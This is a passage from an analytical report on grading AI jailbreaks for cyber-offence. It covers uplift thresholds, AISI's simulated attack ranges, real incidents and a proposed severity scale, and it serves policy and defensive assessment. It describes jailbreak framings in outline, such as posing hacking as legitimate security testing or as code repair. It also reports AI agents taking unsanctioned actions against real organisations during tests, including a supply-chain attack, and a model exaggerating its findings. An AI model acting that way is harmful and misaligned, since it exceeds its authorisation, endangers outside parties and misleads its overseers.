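An attacker with a jailbreak would have to keep Astra working on something similar for dozens of hours without the safeguards or the company's monitoring stopping the work. A technique that produces single answers is far from achieving this, and so was AISI's attack on Fable 5 when the model launched.

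Even this evidence doesn't clearly meet OpenAI's definition, which refers to "many" hardened systems, because OpenAI's own experts describe only two. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI was probably still right to choose the higher rating, since the main consequence was stronger safeguards. A government that cites such a threshold to justify taking a product away from its users should expect to need firmer evidence.

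Amazon's finding reached none of the higher thresholds, according to public accounts. It might have reached Anthropic's Tier 1, because code that exploits a known flaw could help a real operation, but the same code from Claude Haiku 4.5 would have reached it too. A model crosses Amazon's threshold for its own models when it gives a moderately skilled person material help, beyond public research and tools, in discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. If Moussouris is right that the report contained no new vulnerabilities in real code, the finding also fell short of that threshold.

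Several thresholds still refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift without defining the word, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies have to decide for themselves what this means. No single percentage would work as a definition, because a 2-point rise in the success rate of thousands of novices can be as serious as a 20-point rise for a few experts. A reviewer can at least state whose success rate rises, on what task and by how much, so that anyone who disagrees with the judgement knows what it was.

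### Minimum evidence for a claim of serious uplift

The following list is the author's synthesis of these designs and thresholds, and no developer or government has adopted it. Officials may sometimes have to act before all of this evidence exists, but they should then say which parts are missing.

1. **A task that matters.** The jailbroken model does something that was holding attackers back, and the best available alternatives usually fail at it.
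2. **A like-for-like comparison.** The alternative gets the same task, hints, tools and budget. Where the developer cooperates, the unrestricted model does too.
3. **Every attempt.** The results include the failures and cover tasks that the reporter didn't choose.
4. **A gain that survives the margin of error.** The low end of the estimated range is still large enough to worry about, after allowing for repeated attempts at the same flaw.
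5. **A named kind of attacker.** If the claim is about novices, then either novices succeeded in a trial or the model did the whole task without expert help.
6. **The full cost.** The estimate includes the work of jailbreaking the model, the failed attempts and whatever people had to do by hand.
7. **New material.** At least some of the flaws became public after the model's training ended, or never became public, so that the model can't be relying on memory.
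8. **A second tester.** Someone other than the reporter and the developer has repeated the main result, and has recorded the date and the alternatives they tried.

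## From a working exploit to an attack on critical systems

Uplift tests measure what a model can do on a task someone else has prepared. A real attacker also has to find a target, get the exploit to work there and reach a critical system before anyone stops them.

Suppose a thief has a working exploit for the bakery's order form. It no longer works on the bakery, whose programmer has repaired the form, and it won't work on shops that use different software. If he finds a shop that still has the flaw, he may get free cakes, but he can't get into the shop's bank account through the order form. An attack on a larger organisation can fail in more places.

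| Stage | How the attack can fail | What a reviewer would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Few organisations run the vulnerable version, or they keep it off the internet | How many exposed, unrepaired systems exist |
| Making the exploit reliable | The target has different settings or protections from the test machine | Whether the exploit works on several ordinary installations |
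| Getting in | The exploit needs an account or connection that outsiders lack | What access the demonstration assumed |
| Moving through the network | The first computer offers no route to anything valuable | Whether the model can complete a whole attack on a realistic network |
| Avoiding defenders | Someone notices and cuts the attacker off | How the model does when people or software respond |
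| Causing harm | The stolen data is worthless, or the victim quickly restores its systems | What damage would follow, and how long recovery would take |

Most published vulnerabilities never make it through these stages. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, has estimated that attackers are ever seen exploiting only 2% to 7% of them. That estimate predates the models in question, and exploits that are easier to develop could raise it. It also averages over all flaws, including many that are obscure or hard to use, so a reviewer with a reliable exploit for popular software should assume a much higher chance that someone will use it.

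Attackers can also skip stages. A criminal with a stolen password doesn't need an exploit to get in, and someone who only wants to deface a website doesn't need to move through the network behind it. According to public accounts, Amazon's researchers didn't attack a network, so their demonstration didn't test any of the later stages.

### Which stages models help with

In April 2025, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* described automatically combining several exploits into one attack as difficult. Models have since become good at much of the technical work in the middle stages of an attack. On short tasks from Irregular that each tested a single skill, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% for simulated network attacks and 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

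Both models did much worse at evading defences, where Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The other two scores were already close to the maximum, but the evasion score hardly changed between the models even though it had plenty of room to improve.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that models are clumsy at breaking into networks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June paper that tested models on several simulated networks, found that the models left warning signs when the network had defences. They also overlooked less obvious ways in, struggled with long sequences of steps after the first break-in and did much better on some runs than on others. However, they could sometimes disguise malicious code well enough to get past the protection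 on an individual computer.

Noisy attacks are easier to catch only if defenders are monitoring their systems. Suppose they are, and they catch an automated attacker nine times out of ten. A criminal who can attack only one organisation will probably fail, but one who can attack a thousand will get into about a hundred. This fits the general forecast in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient, and let them work at a larger scale, without changing their goals much.

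### AISI's simulated networks

AISI has tested the later stages on its cyber ranges. The first range, The Last Ones, represents a small corporate network. The model starts with network access and must steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps and nine milestones. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI has since built several harder ranges, the hardest of which is Zero Energy.

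The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and, for the last range, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Published in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
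| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Spring | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | A newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

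Mythos Preview's rise from three completions to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that large would turn up in more than a third of such comparisons (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). Its success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence of improvement.

Counting only complete attacks also leaves out partial progress. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. A human attacker could take over where the model got stuck. A larger token budget could also help the model get further. In AISI's earlier tests of seven models, progress rose by a similar amount each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million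 tokens.

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alerts. This matters a great deal in a long attack. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of detecting and stopping each step, independently of the others. An attacker would get through all 32 steps only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). Real steps aren't independent, and some attract far more attention than others, but a model that completes an undefended range could still fail most of the time against a fairly inattentive security team.

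The ability to attack weakly defended networks spread quickly. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and found it behind the leading American models. But the following month, *Sovereign by necessity?* concluded that the ability to break into weakly defended company networks without human help was no longer limited to a small group of closed models.

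### The hardened network

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research areas, protected internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and security software on individual machines. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the models to find. The models had no login details and had to gain administrative control of the research area.

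GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage to complete AISI's Zero Energy range, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen models do this in its earlier ranges, and its chief executive said the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

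Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be on a comparable real network. The fullest list is in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026):

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to them.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation.
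- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A configuration error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers.

The configuration error weakens the result most. AISI had meant the models to break into the network, but they started inside it, a position AISI calls "assumed compromise". The tests are therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

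Other conditions limited the models, which had no internet access or human guidance. AISI thinks better supporting software or a larger budget could have improved the results. It also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who might know when to ignore a dead end.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are not enough to show that these models would almost always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still win all 12 about 5% of the time (0.78¹²). More importantly, all the runs were against one network, Zero Energy. If it happens to contain a flaw that these models are good at finding, they will keep finding it, and a thirteenth run would add little. A test on 12 different networks would have supported a much broader conclusion.

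Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also reports his point that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Unlike real networks, Zero Energy had no staff who make mistakes and no old equipment that people are afraid to switch off.

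Speed may also partly make up for poor evasion. An attack that starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday and takes 15.4 hours ends before 9:30 on Saturday morning. If a company collects alerts but nobody reads them until Monday, it will have a good record of the intrusion but will be too late to stop it. The same attack would be riskier against a company with staff on duty all night.

As with Astra's browser exploit, a jailbreak would have to keep working for many hours to be useful here. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used about 73 million tokens, which gives classifiers and monitoring many opportunities to detect a jailbreak. Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities like Astra's during 2027, which would remove this obstacle.

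### Operational technology

Operational technology means the computers that control physical processes such as power, water and transport. An attacker who wants to damage one of these processes needs more than control of a computer.

Suppose a computer controls the bakery's oven. A thief who gets into the office laptop first needs a connection from the laptop to the oven, and there may not be one. He then has to know which settings burn the bread and which only change the clock. The baker may smell smoke and turn the oven off by hand. To start a fire, the thief also has to defeat a separate cut-off that stops the heating above a certain temperature, regardless of the computer's commands.

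Power stations and chemical plants have much more elaborate versions of these protections. Their engineers build independent safety systems that shut the process down when it leaves safe limits, and operators can often take manual control. An attacker needs to understand the specific plant, and the necessary drawings and settings may exist only there. The attacker can't rely on a model trained on public text to supply them, though a model inside the plant's network might find them in its files.

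In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of an industrial plant with malware now known as Triton. FireEye, the security company that investigated, judged that they had probably been developing a way to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident. The attackers were capable and had already got further than most, but they made a mistake that triggered the safety system they were trying to control.

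Cooling Tower is the closest public test of how models handle such attacks. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure doesn't show that it lacked industrial skills. The newer version completed the attack three times in May, which shows that a model can carry out a simulated industrial attack from start to finish. But Cooling Tower is a single simulation without active defenders, so it can't show how a model would cope with an unfamiliar plant whose operators intervene.

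AISI doesn't appear to have published a newer result on Cooling Tower. Zero Energy is no substitute, because the models' targets there were Windows computers used for research. A claim that Astra could black out a city therefore goes well beyond what either range tested, although Astra would probably do better on Cooling Tower than last spring's models.

Attackers can also disrupt an essential service by disabling the office computers that handle staff rotas, payments or appointments, without touching its physical controls. Evidence from corporate ranges is directly relevant to this kind of attack. The NCSC forecast in November that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028. That could happen without a model that understands turbines. NCSC's *Cyber chief* partly blames the risk on "tech on the cheap", which has left old weaknesses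 for AI to find.

### What has happened on real systems

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The attackers jailbroke Claude by deceiving it into treating the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few key decisions. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

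The campaign suggests that a jailbreak can do harm without producing new exploits. Claude relied mostly on ordinary, publicly available hacking tools and was far less capable at hacking than Mythos, but it gave the attackers the labour of a team that could work on many targets at once. A reviewer who tested the jailbreak only for its ability to find unknown vulnerabilities would have scored it near zero and missed how it helped the attackers. However, the attackers were well organised before they used Claude, and most of their targets seem not to have been breached.

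Authorised intrusions show more clearly what a better model adds. Hacktron, the security company that compared models on a web application, also broke into OpenAI with permission using Opus 5, after struggling with Opus 4.8. This suggests that a better model can determine whether an attack on a real and presumably well-defended company succeeds, though the testers may also have learned from their earlier attempts. Opus 5 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, so at least that kind of work wouldn't have required a jailbreak.

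In summer 2026, models also acted against real systems by accident. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In one case, Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* notes that human judgement, rather than any automatic control, prevented the most serious attempted action.

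Anthropic disclosed four other incidents between July and September in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Nobody jailbroke the models in these incidents or in AISI's. The testers had set them hacking tasks, and AISI had removed some filters. The incidents show that models can cross from a test into real systems without a skilled person directing them, but not that a member of the public could get the same behaviour from a product with its safeguards on.

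A very dangerous flaw can also do less immediate harm than people fear. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, released emergency repairs for two critical flaws. Researchers had found them during ordinary defensive audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people expected mass exploitation. According to SC Media UK, by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

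Those decoys prove that the exploits worked outside the laboratory, on machines connected to the internet. The fast repairs probably helped prevent widespread harm, and several large organisations may also have helped by temporarily restricting access to their sites. Five days is also a short time. Some attackers break in quietly and wait, so the absence of reports by 26 October is weaker evidence against stealthy intrusions than against attacks that wrecked many websites.

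IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* says the NCSC has seen a marked rise since September in attacks by criminals who connect AI models to conventional hacking tools. Some of these attacks took services down or gave attackers a foothold. The NCSC found that they were faster, more persistent and cheaper, but that they used old weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. Installing the available updates would often have helped more against them than preventing a model from finding new weaknesses.

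In late November, an attack disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. The prime minister called it AI-enabled, and CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some services were still offline a week later. Payments continued as normal. The government hasn't said which AI tools the attackers used, so it isn't publicly known whether they jailbroke a commercial model, downloaded an open-weight one or used a product whose safeguards allowed the work. The attack is evidence about jailbreaks only if the attackers used one.

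## Grading the severity of a jailbreak

In June 2026, Anthropic called the Amazon finding minor and officials called it serious, but there was no agreed scale for comparing the two judgements. Within days of the controls ending, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It had worked on the draft with Project Glasswing partners, including Amazon, whose report had started the dispute.

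Grades run from CJS-0 (Informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each grade to be several times more serious than the one below it, so the step from High to Critical is much bigger than the step from Low to Medium.

### How the CJS scale works

A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets from it, while ease of weaponization and discoverability measure how soon it could become a real problem.

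| Axis | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: attackers get no further than with the tools they already have | 4: the output is as good as an expert's or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | 0: the technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with a single prompt, or on the first or second try |
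| Discoverability | 0: finding it took specialists months, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Full score: it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The reviewer first scores capability gain, also called uplift. If the score is zero, as it would be for a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell today, the scoring stops and the grade is CJS-0. Otherwise the reviewer scores the other three axes, and the total points determine the grade.

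That grade is provisional. Reviewers may raise it if they think the points understate the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising a grade include a single output that is alarming by itself, a jailbreak that the developer can't fix soon, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed problem.

Anthropic ties capability gain to knowledge of hacking and ease of weaponization to knowledge of language models. But it also defines ease of weaponization as the effort and skill needed to get from the technique to a working attack, which would seem to include any security work that people do by hand. Amazon's researchers reportedly did several steps by hand, so different reviewers might deduct points for this under capability gain, ease of weaponization, or both.

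*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, gets CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

By September, Anthropic was applying the scale to its own models. It described a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to discover, easy to weaponize and universal, on a model that offers high uplift. It had found no evidence of such a jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1.

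Other developers haven't adopted the CJS scale as it stands, but in November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework with nearly the same axes. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kumari, *Explained*). According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, every axis runs from zero to three. Capability gain and scope make up a severity score, ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up a likelihood score, and the two combine into a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

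In the Forum's version, a score of three for capability gain means the model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards. A jailbreak could get that score while adding very little on tasks where the unrestricted model is barely better than the alternatives, as with Fable 5 on CyberGym.

### The CNAS axes

Shortly before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS proposed its own four axes for the government to use in grading jailbreaks: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion.

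| What the reviewer judges | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Capability gain | Unlocks: from low-severity or already available material to severe harm otherwise out of reach |
| How many requests it works on | Breadth, within cyber | Universality: one prompt, many in one domain, or many across several |
| How long the model keeps going | No separate axis | Depth: a single answer, a conversation, or long work as an agent |
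| How much effort it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Who can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion: from one sophisticated team to a prompt that anyone can copy |

Depth is the most useful addition. AISI's attack on Fable 5 worked at first for single answers and later for several steps of longer tasks, so its depth score would have risen. A reviewer using CJS would have to count this change under capability gain, and could miss it by comparing only the quality of individual answers.

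CNAS has no axis for reliability, so a technique that works on the first attempt could rank the same as one that takes 300 attempts. The diffusion axis partly covers this difference, since other people will struggle to reproduce an unreliable technique.

The CNAS scheme also covers subjects other than cyber. A prompt that unlocked help with both hacking and chemical weapons would rank higher on universality than one that unlocked help with hacking alone, but the two could get the same CJS grade. The difference matters little when deciding whether to restrict a model on cyber grounds, but a government has to worry about both dangers.

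CNAS doesn't assign points or give a rule for combining the axes. This avoids false precision, but two officials could agree about a jailbreak on all four axes and still disagree about whether it is serious.

### What CVSS can and can't teach

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains and which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage the exploit does to the affected system. In version 3.1, a flaw that does no damage scores zero however easy it is to exploit, much as a jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0.

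But a CVSS base score has no equivalent of capability gain. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a web server gets the same base score even if ten other flaws in the server would let the stranger do the same. The score doesn't change when attackers get better tools, whereas a CJS grade can fall as soon as another company releases a model.

For years, US government agencies used CVSS scores to set deadlines for fixing software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts how the US cybersecurity agency CISA replaced this practice with a decision procedure that gives more weight to circumstances. CVSS base scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether the vulnerable system is exposed to attackers. The article cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random.

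CJS has two axes that bear on likelihood, which is an improvement, but neither records whether attackers have been seen using the jailbreak. Security teams supplement CVSS with EPSS, which estimates the chance of someone exploiting a flaw in the next 30 days. An equivalent for jailbreaks doesn't seem to exist and would be hard to build, because usually only developers can see attempts to misuse their models.

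Resilient Cyber also recommends that grades depend on where a company uses the model, since a jailbroken customer service chatbot can do less damage than a jailbroken agent that controls the company's systems. This makes sense for assessing the risk to companies that deploy AI, but it matters less for cyber-offence, where the attacker usually supplies the tools and chooses the target.

### Two grades for the Amazon finding

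Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published a CJS grade for the Amazon finding. The scores below are illustrative and use the Forum's zero-to-three range on every axis.

| Axis | Anthropic's account | The government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models found the same flaws and produced the same exploit | 3: the technique gave access to dangerous abilities that no other company's model matched |
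| Breadth | 1: it worked on several flaws, but only through requests to repair code | 2: it reached other dangerous tasks, though officials haven't said which |
| Ease of weaponization | 3: rewording the request was enough | 3: the same |
| Discoverability | 3: anyone might ask a model to fix some code | 3: the same |
| Likely CJS grade | CJS-0 | CJS-3 |

CJS-3 is an estimate for the government's account. Anthropic's description of a critical jailbreak includes universality, which officials haven't publicly alleged.

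Anthropic's draft supports two different scores for discoverability. A technique that a trusted reporter has kept secret scores zero, and Amazon hadn't published this one on 12 June. But a technique that is very easy to find gets the full score, and a programmer could type "fix this code" without knowing that it was a jailbreak. The higher score makes more sense, because Amazon's silence wouldn't have stopped anyone else from finding the phrase. If Moussouris is right about the manual steps, ease of weaponization should probably be two, but this wouldn't change either grade much.

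The two accounts largely agree that the technique was easy to use and easy to find. The disagreement that affects the grade is over capability gain. Raising that score from zero to one, with Anthropic's other scores unchanged, would move the finding from CJS-0 to a total of eight points out of a possible 12. Raising only breadth, from one to three, would leave it at CJS-0. A technique that worked on more tasks would get a different grade only if at least one of those tasks gave attackers something new.

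Officials had reason to think that Mythos was exceptional. Techzine mentions a report that the National Security Agency had Mythos breaking into classified systems in hours rather than weeks. But that is evidence about the underlying model, while the severity score depends on how much of the model's ability the jailbreak phrase made available. Without evidence that the phrase gave users abilities other models lacked, the public record supports Anthropic's grade better than the government's.

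The CJS-0 rating is still uncertain because Anthropic's comparison may have favoured the weaker models. If it did, a reviewer could reasonably give Fable 5 one point for capability gain, which would raise the finding above informational.

### A universal jailbreak that helps experts

Suppose a researcher spends four months developing text that bypasses a frontier model's cyber safeguards. It works on 90 of the 100 prohibited tasks she tries, usually at the first or second attempt. The model then keeps working for hours. With its help, experienced exploit writers finish in a day what takes them a month with the best alternative. She reports the jailbreak only to the developer.

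This is a universal jailbreak by most definitions. The testing organisation FAR.AI, for example, requires success on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a domain (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model*, 2026). On the Forum's scale, the jailbreak scores three each for capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization, and zero for discoverability. The total is nine out of 12, which is probably a High grade.

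If someone then posts the text online, discoverability rises to three and the jailbreak becomes CJS-4. The text and the model haven't changed, but criminals can now copy and paste the technique. If the developer can't fix the problem soon, reviewers can raise the grade while the text is still secret.

The same text would get a very different grade if it worked on a model that was no better at hacking than one anyone can download for free. FAR.AI's tests found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, across cyber and several kinds of weapons. Finding a working one cost roughly $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Those that unlocked hacking would score high on breadth and discoverability. But if Grok and Gemini offered attackers nothing beyond the alternatives, they would all still be CJS-0 on cyber grounds.

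The same search found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of more than $14,200. Reviewers could use such costs to grade discoverability less subjectively, as long as they remember that a different method might be cheaper.

### Whether the points add up

Very different jailbreaks can have the same total score. A public prompt that saves novices a little time might score one for capability gain, one for breadth, three for ease of weaponization and three for discoverability. A technique known only to one country's intelligence agency might score three, three, one and one. Both total eight, but the prompt could lead to thousands of petty attacks, while the agency's technique could lead to a few serious ones that nobody notices for a year.

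Adding the scores is defensible if each point multiplies the risk. Suppose every point triples the expected harm. A jailbreak that scores two points higher on capability gain and two lower on discoverability would do nine times as much harm per attacker, but a ninth as many attackers would have it, so the total would be the same. Anthropic seems to have something like this in mind, since it calls the scale logarithmic in spirit. But adding works only if a point multiplies risk by about the same factor on every axis, and Anthropic offers no data to show that it does. Officials may also reasonably worry more about a small chance of disaster than about many small frauds with the same total expected harm.

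Multiplication also explains why scoring ends when the capability gain is zero, since the product is then zero. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak that no attacker could ever obtain would be harmless, but Anthropic is right to keep scoring a secret jailbreak because it may leak or a second team may find the same technique.

FIRST dealt with a similar problem in CVSS 4.0 by replacing the old formula with a ranking. Experts compared 270 groups of vulnerabilities by severity, and the scores follow from that order. The Forum could rank jailbreaks the same way fairly easily. Four axes with four levels each give 256 combinations, and excluding the 64 with zero capability gain leaves 192 to rank.

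A ranking would still depend heavily on capability gain. Some dependence is right, because otherwise reviewers would give high grades to famous, easy jailbreaks that offer attackers nothing. But the jump between scores of zero and one is too large, given how sensitive the underlying comparison is to hints, budgets and numbers of attempts. The Forum's version may reduce the jump, since Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain acts as a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A modest gain should then keep the rating modest even if everyone knows the technique. Under either scheme, reviewers could also publish the grade for a capability gain one point higher, so that officials can see how much the grade depends on that score.

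Overlooking savings in labour is also a serious mistake, because it can produce a zero, which ends the scoring. Savings in labour were most of what the espionage group got from Claude in 2025.

### Who gives the grade

The rule against lowering grades offers little protection when a developer grades its own product. If the developer scores capability gain at zero, the score is already at the bottom of the scale and there is nothing to lower. The developer also runs the comparison that produces this score, often with access to models and prompts that outsiders don't have.

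Gleave and Barton-Cooper support the CJS scale but write in AI Frontiers that developers contest the severity of what FAR.AI reports to them, and that one company's top-severity finding might barely interest another. They propose an appeal to an independent expert. A developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the developer would publish statistics on how often this happened. These statistics would reveal whether a company habitually graded its own jailbreaks too low.

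Techzine sees the scale as part of an attempt by Anthropic to write the rules for the whole industry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also involved, which makes it less of a private project, but they sell AI too and would benefit from low grades. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards body such as OWASP to take over. Its author also has some interest in that proposal, as a founding member of AIVSS, OWASP's own scoring system for AI security.

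A public scale makes a developer's own grading easier to check, because critics can point to the score they reject. Under the CNAS proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce the jailbreak, test it against models across the industry and assess its severity. The developer would then no longer be the one making the most important comparison. But the administration was in several disputes with Anthropic in June, so a government grade would be credible only if the graders also published their reasons.

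Even a trusted grade wouldn't determine how to respond to a jailbreak. Anthropic's draft doesn't tie grades to government responses, so a grade of CJS-0 wouldn't have prevented the June order, nor would a CJS-4 require such an order. Leaving this out was probably wise, given what happened with CVSS deadlines. Two jailbreaks with the same grade can need different responses if one developer can repair its safeguards in two days and the other needs two months.

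## Choosing a response and deciding when to end it

A developer or government that has confirmed a jailbreak can respond with anything from closer monitoring of some accounts to withdrawing the model from everyone. The table lists these responses from lightest to heaviest. The speeds are rough and assume a large developer that already has classifiers and monitoring.

| Response | What it prevents | What it costs | How fast it works | How easily it is undone |
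|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | Repeated misuse by people the developer detects | Some privacy, reviewers' time, wrongly banned customers | Hours to days, usually after the model has answered | Easily, by restoring the account |
| Classifier update | The reported technique and close variations on it | More false alarms | Hours for a crude block, weeks for a careful one | Easily |
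| Blocking a category of use | A whole kind of task, if the classifier recognises it | The same task for everyone with a good reason to do it | Days | Easily |
| Identity checks | Misuse by people who can't pass as legitimate users | Privacy, delay, exclusion of some honest users | Weeks, if no system exists yet | Fairly easily, though some customers will have left |
| Suspension by the developer | All further use of the model | The model's benefits to everyone | Hours | Easily, whenever the developer decides |
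| Government ban | The same, even if the developer objects | The same, plus doubt about access to other models | Hours, once officials decide | Only with officials' agreement |

Monitoring bothers honest users least, but it needs records. Anthropic concedes that keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days has real costs with customers.

A classifier update can work from very little evidence. In *Rapid Response* (2024), researchers retrained a filter on a few examples of each new jailbreak. The retrained filter substantially reduced the success of both those jailbreaks and unfamiliar ones, and refused only modestly more harmless requests. But benchmark results don't guarantee a quick repair in a commercial product. Anthropic's June repair took more than two weeks.

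If a developer can't predict which jailbreak wording will work next, it can block the whole task. The programmer at the bakery would then get no help finding the flaw in her order form, however she asked. Such blocks are at least easy to remove, as Anthropic showed when it let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities.

Identity checks work better against some attackers than others. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate that if only vetted users could reach a model, 0.1% of the harm from open public access would remain for the least skilled attackers and 9% for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. These figures are the researchers' judgements and don't account for rejected attackers who switch to another model.

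RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for vetting. It asks who sets the tiers, which published criteria they use, and what people can do if wrongly refused. Outside testers also need more access as models improve, so a scheme that shuts them out would make later jailbreaks harder to find.

A suspension and a ban look the same to users but differ in who can end them. A developer that suspends its own model can restore it the same day, whereas Anthropic had to wait for officials in June. Neither measure recovers what attackers already have, such as saved exploit code.

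CNAS wants the government to match its response to the severity of the jailbreak, and includes the option of helping likely targets improve their security without changing the model. If a jailbreak has produced an exploit for one widely used program, getting the program's maker to fix the flaw protects users from anyone trying to exploit it, including attackers who use a different model.

Developers can also prepare before they know which response they will need. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

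### Fix it or withdraw it

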